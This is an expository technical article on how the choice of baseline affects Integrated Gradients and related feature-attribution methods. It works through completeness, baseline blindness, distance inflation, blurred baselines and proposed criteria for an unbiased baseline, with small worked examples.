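# Baselines for Integrated Gradients and related attribution methods, and whether any is provably unbiased

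## What a baseline does in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score for how much that feature raised or lowered the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, and researchers have since applied it to retinal photographs and electrocardiograms, among other data. To use IG, one has to supply a second input, called the baseline or reference, to compare with the first. The scores depend on which baseline is used.

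When an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a goldfinch, Integrated Gradients scores how much each pixel contributed to that label by comparing the photograph with a baseline image, which is often entirely black. The method fades from black to the photograph in several hundred small steps and computes at each step how strongly the "goldfinch" output responds to a small change in each pixel. A pixel's score is the average of those responses, multiplied by how far the pixel is from black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies this method, with 500 steps, to Inception V4, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Some of the resulting maps look odd. The goldfinch map highlights the green background, and the killer whale map leaves the black parts of the whale dark.

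Let f be the model's output, usually the score of one class, and let x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) be the input. An attribution is a list of n scores, one for each feature. The gradient is also a list of n numbers. Its i-th entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The baseline x' is an input of the same shape as x. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence, and the baseline represents that absence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give another reason to want extra structure in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. One prediction and n unknown scores make an underdetermined system, which has infinitely many solutions.

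### Saturation and the path

The simplest gradient method computes the gradient at x and needs no baseline. It fails under saturation, when the output has flattened out by the time the features reach their actual values. The 2017 paper gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although the output depends only on x.

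Removing features one at a time can also miss features that matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output is i₁ + i₂, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so neither input matters by this test.

IG gets around this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from x' to x. The score of feature i is

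IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor is the difference term, the change in feature i from baseline to input. The second is the average gradient for that feature along the line between them. In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, the difference term is 2, and the score is 1. In the two-input network with baseline (0, 0), the output reaches its ceiling halfway along the line, and each input gets a score of 1/2.

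The baseline enters this formula twice. It sets the difference term, so any feature whose value equals the baseline's gets a score of exactly zero, as with the dark whale. It also determines where the model's gradients are measured. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted Inception V4's output along the line from the baseline, the score of the correct class rose early and then levelled off, with the large gradients concentrated at small values of α. The attributions therefore depend mostly on gradients at images near the baseline, and relatively little on gradients at images that closely resemble the photograph.

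### Completeness

The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. This property is completeness, and the proof takes two lines:

f(x) − f(x') = ∫₀¹ d/dα f( x' + α(x − x') ) dα

= Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

The first line uses the fundamental theorem of calculus and the second uses the chain rule. The 2017 paper states the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from the usual components.

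Software approximates the integral with a sum, and completeness provides a check on whether the sum has enough terms. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, and they recommend adding steps if the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x'). A machine translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

The proof of completeness places no conditions on x', so the identity holds for a black image, a white image or a photograph of a different bird. Scores that add up are therefore no evidence that the baseline is sensible. Completeness supplies one equation for n scores, and the baseline helps determine both the total and how it is divided among the features.

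### Where the baseline came from

The Integrated Gradients formula is the Aumann-Shapley rule, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and which economists use to divide a shared cost. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes a setting in which several agents each demand some amount of a service. If x lists their demands, F(x) is the cost of meeting them all, with F(0) = 0, and more demand never lowers the cost. The baseline is x' = 0, where nobody demands anything.

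In cost sharing, nobody has to choose a baseline, because an agent who demands nothing is absent and serving no one costs nothing. A network's baseline has to be chosen because an input of zero does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent. Unlike the cost in cost sharing, a network's output can also fall as a feature grows, and it can take any value at the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these last two differences undermine a uniqueness claim in the 2017 paper.

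An intermediate step was *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), which treated cost sharing as the special case of attribution in which the variables start at 0, and allowed any starting point. One of its examples is a firm whose spending on an imported good is the product of the amount bought, the foreign price and the exchange rate. Suppose that between two quarters the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each variable's change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30. These total 130.5, well above 86, so a gradient taken at one point can overcount as well as undercount. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from the initial values to the final ones gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

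The baseline here is last quarter, which is hard to object to because the question was why spending changed since then. The question "Why did the network answer goldfinch?" doesn't include a starting point to compare against.

Sun and Sundararajan also noticed that some variables, such as temperature, have no natural zero. IG scores stay the same if both the input and the baseline are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But using zero as the baseline in both units can change the scores, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Categories have the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can mislead because "the meaning of zero can be arbitrary", and one of its examples is encoding gender as a number. With a zero baseline, gender can get a non-zero score only for women if men are 0 and women are 1, and only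 for men if the codes are swapped.

Missingness, the absence of a feature, does not carry over easily from cost sharing to models. In cost sharing, a player can simply be left out of a coalition. Most models can't leave out a feature, because they need a value for every input before they produce any output, and every possible value already means something. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as a feature, where a value of 0 would mean that the patient is dying, not that the reading is missing.

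### What the 2017 paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline x' where the model's score f(x') is near zero. By completeness, the attributions then sum to roughly f(x), so one can read them as dividing up the output itself, without mentioning the baseline.

A baseline with a score of zero can still distort the attributions. For example, a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If it were then used as the baseline for explaining an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope image. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" therefore also asks that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions show only features of the input.

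Their examples follow the type of data:

- For object recognition and for retinal photographs, the baseline is a black image. An image of pure noise would also do, they say, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges.
- For text, it is the all-zero embedding, an embedding being the vector of numbers that represents a word inside the network. In the translation model they zeroed every token except the start and end markers.
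- For molecules, it is an input with all the atom and atom-pair features set to zero.

The first request, that the baseline score near zero, is easy to check but quite weak. A classifier with a thousand classes will give nearly every unaltered photograph without an elephant a score near zero for "elephant". The request can also conflict with the paper's description of the natural baseline as one where the prediction is "neutral". If neutral means an even spread across classes, each class scores 0.001 when there are a thousand classes, which is near zero, but 0.5 when there are two.

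The second request matters most, but the paper gives no way to measure whether a baseline meets it. The paper justifies the black image on the grounds that people would regard it as an absence of signal. It justifies the all-zero embedding differently. Training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words, so a vector of length zero represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. The paper acknowledges that this vector is not a valid input to a text network. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a test that a user could apply to a third kind of data.

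### The same function from different baselines

The near-zero condition leaves much of the choice of baseline open, as a two-feature example shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient of f is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line to the input consists of the points (α, α), so both gradients equal α along it. Each difference term is 1 and the average of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so each score is 1/2.

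If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the line consists of the points (1, α). The first feature does not change, so its difference term and its score are both 0. The second feature changes by 1 and its gradient is x₁ = 1 along the whole line, so its score is 1.

Both baselines have output 0 and both sets of scores add up to 1, so a user who checked only those facts could not tell the baselines apart. Yet one splits the credit evenly and the other gives it all to x₂.

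Every point (a, 0) has output 0, and the same calculation with (a, 0) as the baseline gives scores of (1 − a)/2 for x₁ and (1 + a)/2 for x₂. The scores therefore depend on which zero-output baseline is chosen.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If negative inputs are valid, every pair of attributions that sums to 1 can come from some baseline whose output is exactly zero.

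Asking for an absence of signal favours (0, 0) only if 0 means "absent" for both features, and we can't tell that from the function alone. Suppose x₁ is oxygen, x₂ is a spark, and the output is fire. An investigator who compares the fire with an ordinary room, which has oxygen but no spark, is using (1, 0) as the baseline and will attribute the fire to the spark. An engineer who compares it with an airless chamber with no spark is using (0, 0) and will divide the attribution between the oxygen and the spark. Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that, in their own example, each answer is valid relative to its baseline and the two answer different questions.

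### Other methods that use a reference

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also needs a comparison point. It runs a reference input through the network, records every neuron's activation, and then passes scores back from the output according to how much each activation on the real input differs from the recorded one. As in IG, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x'). Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use all zeros, since that is the background of the images. For DNA sequences they use the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or average over shuffled copies of the sequence. They also observe that the popular shortcut of multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to using a reference of all zeros, so people who use it have a baseline even if they think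 they avoided choosing one.

Occlusion methods cover part of an image and measure how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues later used a patch of random pixels. The grey square and the random pixels each serve as a baseline for the covered region.

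Shapley-value methods are based on cooperative game theory. They switch features on one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average over all possible orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the variant in which a feature that is still off takes its value from x'. For x₁x₂, Baseline Shapley gives the same scores as IG with either (0, 0) or (1, 0) as the baseline, and Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always give the same scores on functions of that type. On other functions, their scores can differ even with the same baseline. For the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues report this example and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result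 over the other.

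## What makes a baseline biased

Researchers may call a baseline biased for any of four reasons. It may match the input's value for a feature, which hides that feature, or differ greatly from that value, which inflates the feature's score. The model may already give the baseline a high score for some class. Finally, the baseline or the inputs between it and x may be unlike anything in the training data. A baseline can have one of these faults without the others, and fixing one can make another worse.

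In each case, the baseline affects the attributions in a way that does not come from the model. Nobody has the true scores for a deep network, so this effect can't be measured as a departure from them. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method defines importance through its own assumptions, including the reference input. Anyone who claims that a baseline is biased therefore has to explain what the scores should have been, and the answer differs for each fault.

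### Baseline blindness

Baseline blindness occurs when a feature scores zero because its value equals the baseline's, as with the black skin of the killer whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes an interactive figure in which the reader picks a colour from a picture and uses it as the baseline. Pixels of the chosen colour always disappear from the attribution map, even if they belong to the main object.

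Switching to another constant colour hides different pixels instead. A white baseline would let the whale's black skin receive attribution but would hide its white patches. The average colour of the dataset hides everything of roughly that colour. The table gives the difference term for three greyscale pixels, with 128 as the average.

| Pixel value | Black baseline (0) | Average baseline (128) | White baseline (255) |
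|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −128 | −255 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | −127 |
| 255 | 255 | 127 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, even if the model relies on that pixel. The choice of baseline can also change a score's sign. If brightening a gray pixel always raises the output, that pixel gets a positive score against a black baseline and a negative one against a white baseline. A heatmap may not show this, because some heatmaps, such as those of Sturmfels and colleagues, plot absolute values.

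In a colour image each pixel is three features, so blindness applies to each channel separately. Against black, a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) can receive attribution only through its red channel. A baseline of zeros is not always black. If the software subtracts the average colour from every image before the network processes it, an all-zero input represents the average colour, so using it as the baseline hides that colour instead of black.

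In an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + ... + gₙ(xₙ), the credit that a hidden feature might have received vanishes. The feature's term is the same at the baseline and at the input, so it cancels out of f(x) − f(x'). When features interact, the credit can go to other features instead. In the fire example, the spark received the whole score under the baseline (1, 0), including the credit that oxygen might have received.

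A baseline's blindness to values that match it does more harm when the matching value is alarming. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient whose blood sugar reading really is 0, so a good model predicts a high risk. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for that prediction.

### Should a missing feature score zero?

One defence of these zero scores is that the baseline represents absence, so a feature with the baseline's value is absent and should not get credit for the prediction. Sturmfels and colleagues note that Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged the zero scores, and that the zeros are central to what a baseline is.

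The defence works if the baseline's value can only mean absence, but fails if the same value can also be a real observation. In a model of molecules, a zero for some pair of atoms means that the molecule lacks the pair. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline must itself be a possible input, so its values could be either placeholders for missing features or valid values that happen to be the same. The whale's black pixels aren't missing, since the camera recorded dark skin there, and neither is the patient's blood sugar.

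One can average the output over the values a feature might have taken instead of replacing the feature with a placeholder. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* rejects this method as extremely slow, useful only for images, and barely better than a fixed baseline.

Even a real absence can matter to the model. A network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, drawn in white ink on a black background, probably uses the blank pixels on the left of a 3, where an 8 has ink. With a black baseline, those pixels all score zero. Zero is correct as a measure of what the ink in the picture contributed, but I suspect most people who look at a heatmap want to know which pixels the network relied on, and for that zero is wrong.

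### Scores inflated by distance

The difference term also gives more weight to values far from the baseline, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) observes. With a black baseline, a pixel of value 5 needs an average gradient 51 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score. The dark pixel can still get a nonzero score, but in practice that score will usually be tiny.

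Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, tested IG with a black baseline on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions. When they changed an image's brightness or saturation, IG failed to pick out dark parts of the object, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot. They call this a colour bias and stress that it comes from the baseline, not the trained model.

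Weighting a feature by its distance from the baseline is sometimes justified. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, contrast pixels with investments. If the features are sums that partners put into a business, a partner who invested more deserves a larger share of the return. But a bright pixel has not contributed more to recognising a dog just because it is bright. A large difference term therefore inflates a score when distance from the baseline does not measure an amount of something relevant.

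Deleting the difference term does not work either, because the completeness proof depends on it and the average gradients alone do not generally add up to f(x) − f(x').

### The maximum-distance baseline

Integrated Gradients is blind to input values that match the baseline, so one remedy is to choose a baseline as far as possible from the input at every pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues use the valid image with the greatest L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values) from the input x. Each difference can be maximised separately, so every value below 127.5 gets a baseline of 255 and every value above it gets a baseline of 0.

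Every difference term is then at least 127.5 in size, so blindness disappears. Inflation by distance also shrinks, because no difference is more than twice as large as any other, whereas with a black baseline that ratio has no upper limit.

The drawback is that the baseline is a negative of the photograph. A black whale in a pale sea becomes a white whale in a black sea, with the outline intact. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image contains a lot of information about the original, so the attributions no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information. The outline, which the network may rely on partly to recognise a whale, is present at both ends of the path.

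The path from the negative to the original is also odd, because its halfway point is a uniform grey if the picture contains only pure black and pure white. The whale's shape fades out over the first half of the path and returns over the second, and any output lost on the way to grey cancels against any regained afterwards.

### A baseline that favours a class

A baseline is neutral if the model's output on it favours no class. With any other baseline, the attributions partly reflect the baseline itself.

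*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a skin-cancer dataset in which black is strongly associated with melanoma, and rejects the black baseline for that reason. Its stated objection is that this baseline is blind to the lesion, which is nearly black, so its difference terms are close to zero. But the association also suggests that a network trained on such data might give a plain black image a high melanoma score. Suppose it gives the black image 0.6 and a photograph of a lesion 0.9. By completeness, the attributions add up to 0.3, and they explain only why the photograph scores higher than the black image.

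The blood-sugar model shows how a baseline can also give credit to an unremarkable feature. In an additive model, the gradient for feature i depends only on xᵢ, so the feature's IG score is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ). Suppose the blood-sugar term is 1 at a reading of 0, falls linearly to 0 at a reading of 70, and stays at 0 above that. A patient with an ordinary reading of 90 gets a score of 0 − 1 = −1 against the zero baseline, which makes blood sugar look like a powerful reason for the patient's low risk. Against a baseline of 85, the score is 0. The zero baseline gives −1 because the model assigns high risk to a reading of 0, not because the baseline is blind to the patient's reading.

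Users can partly check for this fault by running the model on the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that a zero baseline often gives an output near zero, and calls this baseline a reasonable but arbitrary choice. But according to Choi and colleagues, models whose training included altered copies of images, such as blurred or recoloured ones, can be at least as confident about a blurred or lightly noised baseline as about the original image.

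Choi and colleagues also look at the whole path, arguing that if the baseline lacks the features that matter, the model's confidence should rise steadily on the way to the input. They measured this with a rank correlation that equals 1 when confidence rises at every step. For standard IG, the averages over six image networks ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. But these figures are hard to interpret as a measure of evidence in the baseline. An output that climbs early and then levels off will fluctuate slightly along the flat stretch, and these small dips lower a rank correlation as much as large drops would.

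### Inputs unlike the training data

A baseline is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Few photo collections contain uniformly black images, and no living patient has a blood sugar of 0. Training barely constrains how a model behaves on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

Being unlike ordinary inputs is a separate fault from favouring a class. A photograph of a different bird is an ordinary input but contains a lot of evidence for another species, while a black image may favour no class even though it is unlike any photograph.

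The path can leave the training distribution even if both of its ends are realistic. The midpoint between two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the interpolated images would belong to the training distribution only under a "strange convexity assumption". A set is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, and the set of natural photographs is not convex.

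For a black baseline, the points on the path are darkened copies of the photograph. Those near the input look slightly underexposed, and the network may well have been trained on similar images. But in the Inception V4 example, the large gradients were near the baseline, so the images that most influenced the scores were the darkest and least like the training data.

Sturmfels and colleagues say the use of inputs from outside the training distribution is still debated. The concern is that a network's behaviour on such inputs may not explain its prediction on an ordinary photograph, though one could argue that this is still how the network behaves.

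### Statistical bias is something else

In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the quantity it estimates. This kind of bias doesn't depend on whether the quantity is worth estimating, and it is easy to confuse with baseline bias when a method draws its baselines at random.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced expected gradients (EG), which averages IG over baselines drawn from a chosen distribution. To estimate this average, the software repeatedly draws a baseline x' and a position α on the path from x' to the input, multiplies the gradient at that position by the difference between the input and x', and averages the results.

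For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with the baseline fixed at 0 and the input at 2, the IG score is 1. A uniform random draw of α gives an estimate of 2 half the time and 0 the other half. These estimates average to 1, so the estimator is unbiased even though no single draw is correct. By contrast, always measuring the gradient at the input gives 0, which is a systematic error.

If the distribution of baselines contains only the black image, the sampling procedure is still unbiased in the statistical sense, but it converges to scores of zero for all black pixels, even those that affect the model's output. Taking more samples reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't correct those scores.

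### An explicit criterion

Most complaints about biased baselines come without a definition of an unbiased one. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, do give a definition. They approximate the change in output between input and baseline by a Taylor expansion, a polynomial in the differences

Δᵢ = x'ᵢ − xᵢ

which are the difference terms with the sign reversed. In their framework each feature's attribution is built from terms of this polynomial, so it depends heavily on Δᵢ. With a constant baseline, they argue, a feature far from the constant may get too much credit and a feature close to it too little. Their example is a corgi explained against a black image, where IG gives the white areas far higher scores than the black ones.

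Under their criterion, a baseline is unbiased if Δᵢ is similar to Δⱼ for any two features i and j.

This condition rules out inflation by distance, and also blindness unless every difference is close to zero. A baseline can meet it and still favour a class or look unlike the training data. The maximum-distance baseline comes close to meeting the condition in the size of the differences, but not in their signs, because Δᵢ is at least 127.5 for dark pixels and at most −127.5 for light ones.

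The criterion also assumes that all features share a unit, as pixels do but the entries in a patient's record do not. Suppose a record contains age in years and weight in kilograms, and the baseline differs from the patient by 10 years and 10 kilograms, so the two differences are numerically equal. Converting the weights to grams raises the weight difference to 10,000 and leaves the age difference at 10. If the model is adjusted to accept grams, the IG scores do not change, because the gradient for weight shrinks by the same factor by which the difference grows. The baseline would therefore count as unbiased in kilograms but biased in grams, even though it produces the same attributions.

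### Shifting every feature by the same amount

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to make every difference equal to a constant c. The baseline is then

x' = x + c

with c added to every feature. For an image, this is the same photograph, slightly brighter or darker.

A short calculation shows what this does to a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so the average along the path is also wᵢ. The difference term is xᵢ − (xᵢ + c) = −c. Therefore

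IGᵢ(x) = −c × wᵢ

In a linear model, only the difference between the input and the baseline can make the scores vary from one input to another. The constant shift makes this difference the same for every feature and every input, so the scores do not depend on the input. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ and c = −1. The inputs (10, 0) and (0, 10) have outputs of 20 and −10, yet both get the scores 2 and −1. With a baseline of zero, the scores would be 20 and 0 for the first input, and 0 and −10 for the second. An attribution is supposed to explain a particular prediction, but the constant shift has turned it into a list of the model's weights.

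In a nonlinear model the gradients still vary with the input, and the score is −c times the average gradient between the baseline x + c and x. For a small c, this is nearly the ordinary gradient at x multiplied by a constant, which brings back saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a shift of c = −0.5 puts the baseline at 1.5, where the function is flat, so the score is 0 even though x is the only feature.

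Deng and colleagues recognise part of the problem, writing that such baselines solve the bias issue but "usually don't make a difference to the output of the model". The model still classifies a slightly brighter goldfinch as a goldfinch, so by completeness the attributions add up to almost zero and leave the prediction unexplained. The constant shift avoids blindness and unequal distances by using a baseline that strongly favours the class in question.

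A large shift can push pixels outside the valid range. If a photograph contains both pure black and pure white, every non-zero c pushes some pixel below 0 or above 255. Clipping the values back into range makes the method blind to some pixels again. With c = 50, a white pixel stays at 255 in the baseline, so it gets zero attribution.

The 2021 version of the framework adds that the baseline should significantly lower the model's output. This requirement is sensible, and the constant shift usually fails it. As an alternative, both versions propose averaging over baselines whose differences from the input are drawn from a low-variance distribution, such as faint Gaussian noise, though this may change the output just as little.

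### Which methods get credit, and on what evidence

Deng and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes three principles for a good attribution: a low error in the Taylor approximation, a correct assignment of the polynomial's terms to features, and an unbiased baseline. According to a table in the paper, gradient times input follows none of these principles, DeepLIFT follows one, and IG follows two. Expected gradients is the only method the table marks as having an unbiased baseline.

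The paper argues for this credit but does not prove it. Its theorems show how each method allocates the Taylor terms. Expected gradients averages IG's allocation over the chosen baselines, and this holds for any choice, including a distribution concentrated on the black image. The paper's argument for the baseline itself is that averaging makes any one baseline less likely to dominate, but no theorem shows that the resulting scores satisfy the criterion.

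The name of the method does not determine whether its baselines are biased either. Deng and colleagues describe Gaussian noise around the input as a common choice of distribution, whereas Erion and colleagues use the training data. The differences between a photograph and a random training image vary widely from pixel to pixel, so each training image used as a baseline violates the criterion.

The credit looks even less principled in the 2021 version, where Deng and colleagues' table also lists Shapley values and Grad-CAM as unbiased. Grad-CAM scores coarse image regions using a network's last convolutional layer. Shapley values, they say, are often computed by setting absent features to 0, which is a constant baseline. For a linear model with a zero baseline, Shapley values and IG scores are both wᵢxᵢ, yet the table lists only Shapley values as unbiased.

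Deng and colleagues also ran two benchmarks in the 2020 paper, comparing gradient times input, two forms of occlusion, DeepLIFT, IG and EG. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they removed square patches from the images and measured infidelity, which is how badly the attributions predict the resulting change in output. They repeated the test on three small networks. Methods that followed more of the principles tended to have lower infidelity.

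An experiment on ImageNet measured how well the attributions located the labelled object. For each image, it computed the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object, where n was the number of pixels in the box. The experiment used only images in which the box covered less than a third of the picture. On VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet18, the share inside the box tended to rise with the number of principles.

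Neither trend isolates the effect of the baseline. Only EG follows all three principles, so the only evidence for the third is the comparison between EG and IG on each network. Unlike IG, EG averages many maps, which could improve its results by smoothing out noise even if the individual baselines were no less biased. The constant shift, which meets the criterion exactly, was not tested. The bounding-box test gives high scores to maps that highlight the object, whether or not the network relied on it.

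*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), a later paper in this line of work, drops the criterion of an unbiased baseline. It again proposes three principles, but these concern how a method allocates the effects of single features and of interactions between features. Integrated Gradients now satisfies all three.

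## Blurred baselines

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to every pixel that has the same colour as a constant baseline. A blurred copy of the photograph can serve as a baseline with no single colour. It keeps the broad layout of light and dark but loses the detail.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour d pixels away gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. With σ = 10, a neighbour 10 pixels away counts 61% as much as the pixel itself, and one 30 pixels away counts about 1%. The weights add up to 1, so an area of uniform colour stays the same.

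### Blur as a stand-in for deletion

Using blur to represent missing content came from a different kind of explanation. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the smallest part of an image whose deletion sharply lowers a classifier's score. They considered replacing the deleted part with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the same region.

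Fong and Vedaldi's method adjusts a mask, which sets how much of each pixel to delete, over 300 rounds of gradient descent. The resulting mask can create a pattern that confuses the network instead of removing the object. In one of their examples, with a constant colour as the replacement, the mask left a pole standing and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. Constant colours and noise make such patterns easier to produce because they can create strong contrasts, whereas blur only softens what is already there. Fong and Vedaldi also wanted a "naturalistic or plausible imaging effect", and an out-of-focus camera produces blur. Blur alone did not solve the problem, so they also had to smooth the masks and shift them randomly by a few pixels.

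*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) set σ, the standard deviation of its Gaussian blur, to 10 because that gave a significantly blurred image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) kept the same value when it reused the method. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes blurring as the form of deletion that the 2017 paper recommends.

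### Integrated Gradients from a blurred copy

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* turned this stand-in into a baseline for IG. The user blurs the photograph x with a chosen σ to get x'. The difference x − x' is then the detail that the blur removed. An image on the straight line between them,

x' + α(x − x')

is the blurred photograph with a fraction α of that detail restored. IG averages the gradients over these images, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), which is how much more strongly the network favours the class in the sharp picture than in the blurred one.

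A row of six pixels shows how this affects the scores. Its values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a dark area next to a bright one. The blur replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting the end value twice where a neighbour is missing.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
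| Difference from blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference from black baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two pixels at the edge differ from the baseline. If the model simply adds up the six values, every gradient is 1, so each pixel's score equals its difference from the baseline. The flat areas score zero and the two edge scores cancel, so the total is zero. Completeness requires this total because the blur doesn't change the sum of the pixels, so the model outputs 3 for both rows. With a black baseline, the three bright pixels would each score 1.

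For a model that detects the edge, f = x₄ − x₃, the blurred baseline gives more sensible scores. The output is 1 for the input and 1/3 for the baseline, and pixels 3 and 4 each score 1/3. A black baseline would give pixel 4 a score of 1 and pixel 3 a score of 0, although the edge depends as much on pixel 3 being dark as on pixel 4 being bright.

The blurred baseline fails for f = x₅, a model whose output depends only on pixel 5. That pixel scores zero because its neighbours have the same value, so the blur left it unchanged. This is baseline blindness again, but it affects pixels in uniform regions rather than pixels of a particular colour. Most of the killer whale's flank would still score close to zero, because the skin around each pixel is equally black.

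Blurring changes fine texture much more, by contrast. The striped row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3. All six pixels differ from the baseline, and the middle four differ by 2/3, twice as much as the pixels beside the edge in the single-edge row. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore describe the blurred baseline as biased towards high-frequency information, meaning values that change over short distances.

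Smooth shading also disappears. For a slight blur, a Taylor expansion of the image gives

x − x' ≈ −(σ²/2) ∇²x

where ∇²x, the Laplacian, measures how far a pixel departs from the average of its surroundings. It is zero wherever brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, as it roughly does across a clear sky.

Whether this bias does any harm depends on the model. If a network identifies dogs by their fur, blurring removes the texture it relies on, so the scores can show where that texture was. But a blurred red tomato is still red, so for a network that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, f(x) − f(x') is close to zero and the scores can reflect almost nothing except the tomato's outline.

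### Choosing the width

A small σ can leave the object recognisable. The network then still has high confidence in the class being explained when given the baseline, so the attributions add up to little. No single width avoids this for every class, because some objects stay recognisable under more blur than others. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, the 2020 paper that introduced Blur Integrated Gradients, a network gained most of its confidence in "steel arch bridge" as σ fell from 6 to 3, and in "Maltese dog" as σ fell from 3 to 0. Blurring at σ = 3 would therefore have removed most of the evidence for the dog but left the bridge recognisable to the network.

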